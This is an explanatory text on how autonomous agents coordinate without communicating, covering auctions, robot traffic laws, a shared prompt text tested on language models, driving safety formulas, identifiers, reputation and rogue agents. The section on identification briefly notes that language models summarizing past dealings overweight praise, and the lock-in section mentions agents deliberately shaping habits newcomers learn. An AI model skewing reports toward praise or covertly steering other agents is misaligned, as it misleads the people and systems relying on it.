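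One example is a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers for each call. If the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, a carrier that could profitably charge 18 cents a minute may bid 21, hoping that nobody else bids below 22. The carriers then spend money guessing each other's bids. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, no carrier can gain by bidding anything but the lowest price it would accept. With honest bids of 18, 20 and 23 cents, the customer pays 20, two cents more than the winner bid, in exchange for honest bidding.

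The carriers communicate by sending bids, but rules can also guide agents that send nothing. Rosenschein and Zlotkin wanted rules to be efficient, stable, simple and symmetric. A symmetric rule gives no agent a special role. On the Austin street, such a rule has to use something that differs between the vehicles, such as their direction. "Northbound goes first" treats the two companies alike. If each company's taxi is northbound in half of the meetings, each company averages 3.5, the same as with an arbiter's coin.

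### Traffic laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied such rules, which they called *social laws*. One of their examples was a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a Stanford building, programmed by different members of the department. No programmer could foresee every interaction, especially as robots came and went. If the robots had to negotiate or appeal to a central controller whenever their paths crossed, they might do little else. But if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

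Shoham and Tennenholtz then designed complete traffic laws for robots on a grid with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Robots receive new destinations at unpredictable times, and two robots collide if they occupy the same point.

One simple law for robots on a grid sends them all around the same fixed loop, which passes through every point. Every robot moves one point per turn, so they keep their spacing and never collide, even if they have no sensors. Each robot eventually reaches every destination, but on a 10-by-10 grid it needs 99 moves to reach the point just behind it.

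A better law assumes that robots can sense others one point away. It turns some grid lines into one-way streets, which alternate in direction and enclose blocks of the grid. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one traveling along a column has priority. A robot may make only a few turns before it enters a block, where more complicated rules apply. If the grid is large and the robots are few, a trip that would take $t$ moves on an empty grid takes at most about $t+2n$. A trip of length $n$ can therefore take up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid, but the robot can still plan its own route.

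### What makes a law useful

A law must prevent clashes, but forbidding all movement would do that. On a narrow street, a rule against entering while another vehicle is in sight would prevent every collision there but leave two taxis waiting at opposite ends. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore add a second condition. The designer lists the situations that agents may need to get into, such as being at a given address. A law is useful if an agent in any listed situation has a permitted plan that is certain to get it to any other listed situation, whatever permitted actions the other agents take.

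The two conditions are in tension because a stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent with fewer plans. Coen argues in *Non-Deterministic Social Laws* that the original framework can be too strict because its laws apply even where a conflict is very unlikely. For example, a taxi that must stop before every narrow street at four in the morning loses time, even though it will almost never meet another vehicle there. Coen's alternative accounts for how the agents are likely to behave and allows a small risk of conflict in return for efficiency.

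Finding a useful law can be hard even for a computer. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the system grows. They also identified conditions under which it can be solved efficiently. A designer can tolerate a slow search, since it has to find the law only once unless the system changes. *Automated synthesis of social laws in STRIPS* (2020) describes a program that searches through possible laws and checks whether each one stops agents from interfering with each other while still letting them reach their goals.

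### A text that mentions no particular game

All these laws apply to situations that the designer has described in advance. Hayler and colleagues propose something more general, a short text called a *coordination-friendly definition* that every developer would give its agents. The text doesn't refer to any particular game, so an encounter between agents that share it can still count as one without communication.

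In their hand-written version, an agent avoids any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It checks whether a different but equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether players in the same position could swap the roles in its plan. Nearly every action relies on some convention, so the agent must also judge whether the convention is arbitrary or essential.

In Cat and Dog, using the light to signal the animal fails the test because "on" could mean either one. Removing the wall passes because it lets the other player see the animal. The test is less helpful when two taxis meet on a narrow street. The two good outcomes are "I go and you wait" and "you go and I wait," and both fail because the taxis could swap roles.

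Hayler and colleagues added the text to the agents' prompts. In the main test, text agents played nine games with copies of themselves. The table shows how often the researchers counted a game's outcome as a coordination failure.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, no text | Grok 4.1 Fast, with text | GPT-5.2, no text | GPT-5.2, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
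| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Permuted Levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. Each figure comes from only 50 or 100 games, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

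In Brittle Bridge, Grok failed more often with the text, but less severely. Without the text, some pairs broke the bridge, which carries a 1,000-point penalty, and the average score was about −150. With it, each agent tended to wait for the other to step onto the bridge, and the average was −16. Two taxis that avoided any plan with arbitrary roles would probably also wait for each other.

The text lowered scores most in Ad-Hoc Conventions, the ten-round signaling game. Grok's average score fell from about 96 to exactly 50, and GPT-5.2's fell from about 83 to 50, because the agents took the safe option every time and never built a convention. For Grok, that is a large loss for removing a 4% failure rate. The text might be more worthwhile between models from different companies, which would probably have more trouble learning each other's signals, but the researchers did not test text agents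 from different companies in this game.

They did do so in Cat and Dog, with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 paired in every combination. Without the text, average scores for individual pairings ranged from −1 to 7. With it, every pairing scored exactly 5 in each of its five games. This is the best evidence that a shared text can help agents from different developers, though it comes from one very simple game with an obvious safe option.

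Code agents, which write a whole program in advance, benefited much less. In Cat and Dog, the average score when different models' programs played together rose from −0.51 to 4.46, but in Tiny Hanabi Fixed it fell from 9.53 to 7.10. Most of the programs in that game had shared an alphabetical convention that worked, and an agent that avoids all arbitrary conventions loses that one too. Hayler and colleagues add that code agents changed their programs in response to the text but rarely handled the unusual cases.

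The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to search for a better text by proposing changes to candidates over 20 rounds. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a critic revised them to comply with each candidate. Candidates scored well if the revised programs worked with one another. The winning text is about a third as long as the hand-written one. An agent following it should prefer actions that would still make sense if its partner read the situation in any of several plausible ways, and avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

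This shorter text helped Grok more than the hand-written one did, even when Grok played as a text agent, a setup the search had not used. It also brought modest gains when programs from different models played together. Neither text improved scores in the reduced version of Hanabi. This search can only measure how agents perform after reading a text, so unlike the search for social laws, it proves nothing about the text it finds.

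### Driving rules and military encounters

Road traffic already has laws, but many are too vague for a program to follow directly. A driver must keep a "safe" distance, for instance. In 2017 the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that turns such phrases into formulas. For a car traveling at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the minimum safe distance is

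$$v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The formula covers the worst case that the rules treat as reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes at the hardest rate assumed for it, $b_{\max}$. The rear car accelerates at rate $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$, then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second and the rear car takes half a second to react. During that time it could accelerate at up to 3 meters per second squared. It will then brake at 4 or more, while the front car could brake at up to 8. The safe distance is about 43 meters. If the rear car's maker assumes that the front car can brake at only 6, the distance drops to about 35 meters. Two makers can therefore use the same formula and still disagree about what is safe. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE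 published a standard, IEEE 2846, that specifies what kinds of assumptions about other road users such safety models need. It does not set values for those assumptions or require anyone to use Mobileye's rules.

Cars can follow these rules without radio, since each car can measure distances and speeds for itself. The rules also define when a vehicle has behaved improperly, which helps establish who is to blame for a crash. But they are mainly meant to prevent collisions. Two taxis that each wait for the other to give way are both obeying Mobileye's principle that right of way is given, not taken. Resolving the Austin jam would require another rule about who backs up.

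Armed forces have used rules of this kind for decades. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required warships to stay clear of each other's formations and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. A crew could follow either rule without communicating with the other ship. The agreement also provided for communication by flag, sound and light signals.

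In 2021 the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. As of 2025, no states had signed one. It could include rules that work even when radios are jammed, such as a minimum distance between patrolling drones or a ban on firing first. A cap on the number of drones sent would stop the escalation between the two border systems that responded to each other's drones with equal or larger numbers.

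States have reasons to hesitate before agreeing to such rules, however. A commander who knows that enemy drones always retreat when an aircraft comes within 500 meters can use the rule to herd them. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a drone's software contains the rule. Agreements about visible behavior, such as distance, are easier to verify than agreements about how a system decides.

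### Identifying the agent and its principal

A rule has more force if breaking it has consequences, and that usually requires knowing who broke it. A software agent may have no equivalent of a license plate. Reid and colleagues recommend that organizations whose agents share an environment link every agent to a principal that others can verify. They also recommend a shared log that reveals any tampering, in which each organization cryptographically signs the record of what its own agents did. The signature stops an organization from later denying that it vouched for the record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

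Without a shared log, each company can see only its own part of an incident. If company A's agent deletes a file because company B's agent mislabeled it, A's records show a correct deletion and B's may show nothing unusual.

Identifiers are harder to arrange on the open internet. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for them exist, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents in general. A commercial platform can identify its own agents, but people who run their own agents have no comparable issuer. An agent that misbehaves can therefore return under a new name. Identifiers are also difficult to cancel when nobody knows who might rely on them. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which works better for short tasks than for agents that run for months.

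Reid and colleagues compare the gap with one websites once had. Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, helped make secure connections nearly universal by issuing certificates to any site that could prove it controlled its address. Identification has advanced furthest in payments. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets a merchant and the banks involved recognize when an agent has made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf.

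Reputation systems depend on reliable identifiers. If one principal can register many agents, those agents can praise one another and make a dishonest seller look popular. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues add that language models summarizing past dealings tend to give praise too much weight, so a reputation system must reward people and agents for reporting bad experiences. They found no system in use that solves both problems. In CoopEval, even accurate records of past behavior raised cooperation much less than repeated meetings did.

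Not all of these arrangements require a channel between the agents when they meet:

| Arrangement | What somebody must settle first | What an agent needs at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination-friendly definition | A general text | Only its own view of the situation |
| Traffic law | A rule for that kind of encounter | A view of the other's position and movement |
| Fixed identifier | Who issues it and how to read it | A view of the identifier |
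| Reputation | Identifiers and a shared registry | A connection to the registry |
| Negotiation | A language or protocol | A channel to the other agent |

A Waymo can use a license plate to identify another vehicle as a Zoox, and Waymo's engineers may know how those behave. The plate is not a channel, because the taxi can't change it to send a new message. Looking up a reputation does require a connection, though to a third party instead of the other agent, so a jammed or hidden agent can't do it.

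Liability can work without a connection during the meeting, because a court or regulator acts afterward. On the shared server, running at full speed gains an agent 2 points if the other holds back and 1 point if it doesn't. A fine of more than 2 points outweighs the gain in both cases if investigators trace every violation. The fine must be more than 4 points if they trace half of violations, and more than 20 if they trace one in ten.

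### Developers still have to communicate

One objection is that these arrangements only move the communication from the agents to their developers. If the developers can talk to each other, there seems to be less reason to study agents that don't communicate.

One conversation between developers can cover millions of encounters, including those in which radio is useless. The developers can agree on a right-of-way rule or a page of text without lending out their models, as joint training would require, or showing their code, as they would for programs that read each other. If a public authority sets the rule, the developers may not need to talk to each other. That would also be safer for competitors, because an agreement between them about how their agents set prices could be illegal.

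Some rules help a developer even if no other developer adopts them. In Cat and Dog, a first player that removes the wall earns 5 with any partner that names the animal it sees, whether or not the partner's developer has heard of the coordination-friendly definition. But an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing unless enough others do the same.

The complaint is stronger when the developers want different rules. They then face a bargaining problem that general principles may not settle. Norm-adaptive agents and safe Pareto improvements reduce how much the developers have to agree on, but both require some preparation. States in conflict, or companies that don't know which others are building agents, may have no chance to prepare together.

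### Agents whose makers did not adopt the rule

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every programmer would obey the rules. Southey, in *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, tested what happens when one doesn't, using a slightly simplified version of their one-way street law. Eight law-abiding robots shared a 48-by-48 grid with one rogue for 10 million turns. This is a student's course paper on a toy system, so the results are weak evidence about real traffic, but they show two weaknesses in the law.

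A rogue robot can sabotage a law fixed in advance. Without a rogue, each robot reached about 63,400 destinations. When a rogue parked permanently at a busy junction, every other robot was stuck behind it within 300 turns, and those robots reached an average of one destination each. The law required them to wait for the robot in front and gave them no way around it.

The other weakness is that developers can gain by breaking the rules. A rogue robot that ignored the one-way streets but avoided other robots reached nearly 314,000 destinations without a collision, almost five times as many as the law-abiding robots. It could do this because the others' obedience made them easy to predict. If many developers built such robots, the advantage would shrink and collisions would probably follow.

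Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, looked for laws that agents would have no reason to break. The theory assumes that agents judge each action by its worst possible result, as a company might if it had promised its customers a certain level of service. A law is *stable* if, as long as the other agent obeys it, all permitted actions guarantee an agent the same payoff and no forbidden action guarantees more.

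The right-of-way rule on the Austin street passes this test because it selects one of the two good equilibria. On the shared server, the rule "both hold back" fails because each agent gains by breaking it. No other law for that game is stable and guarantees both agents more than 1.

A law that leaves agents some freedom can be more stable than a convention that fixes each agent's exact action. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a server with two disks. If both use the disks normally, each gets a payoff of 2, whether or not they pick the same disk. If one agent takes over a disk instead, everything else on the server slows down and the other agent gets 1. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are similar.

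| A's choice | B uses disk 1 | B uses disk 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use either disk normally | 2 | 2 |
| Take over disk 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Take over disk 2 | 3.5 | 0 |

Under the convention "A uses disk 1 and B uses disk 2," A knows where B is, so it gains by taking over disk 1. Every other convention that gives both agents 2 has the same flaw. Under the law "use either disk, but never take one over," A doesn't know where B is and a takeover might leave it with nothing, so it obeys. If B picks a disk at random, a takeover averages only 1.75, so even an agent that maximizes its average payoff would obey. Tennenholtz proves that such cases exist and that some encounters have no stable law.

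For those encounters, somebody has to change the payoffs. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint is not enough to protect a shared resource, because agents that hold back soon lose out to those that don't. They recommend that whoever runs the shared environment impose quotas or prices, and automatically slow all the agents down when total use gets too high. This works on a server with an owner, but on the open internet a developer should expect its agent to meet some agents that follow no rule. The developer should therefore avoid laws that leave its agent helpless when one of them blocks its way.

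### Rules that become hard to change

A rule settled early may turn out to be unfair. Suppose Waymo's depot is in the south of the city, so that its taxis are northbound in 80% of their meetings with Zoox's. Under "northbound goes first," Waymo averages 3.8 per meeting and Zoox 3.2. Zoox can't do better by breaking the rule on its own, since a taxi that refuses to yield causes a jam. The rule therefore works without enforcement, but it also stays in place after people have noticed its faults.

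Makers can write the rule to guard against some of this. If northbound vehicles go first on odd dates and southbound vehicles on even dates, both companies average about 3.5 wherever their depots are. Makers can also follow *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998), which recommends choosing, among the useful laws, one that restricts agents as little as possible. An agent whose abilities or goals change can then usually find a new way to act without disturbing the others.

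Lock-in can also happen without an official rule. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of language models developed shared conventions and strong collective biases without anyone directing them. They warn that informal habits become hard to change once enough agents follow them, and that agents could deliberately shape the habits newcomers learn. Developers or a public authority can at least review a written rule.

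The change itself is risky. If the taxis switch to "southbound goes first" but half of all vehicles have not yet received the update, half of the meetings pair an old rule with a new one. The average payoff falls to 2, the same as if every taxi tossed its own coin. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, it dealt with this problem by having every driver change on the same morning. A robotaxi company can update its whole fleet overnight, but all the companies have to do so on the same night.
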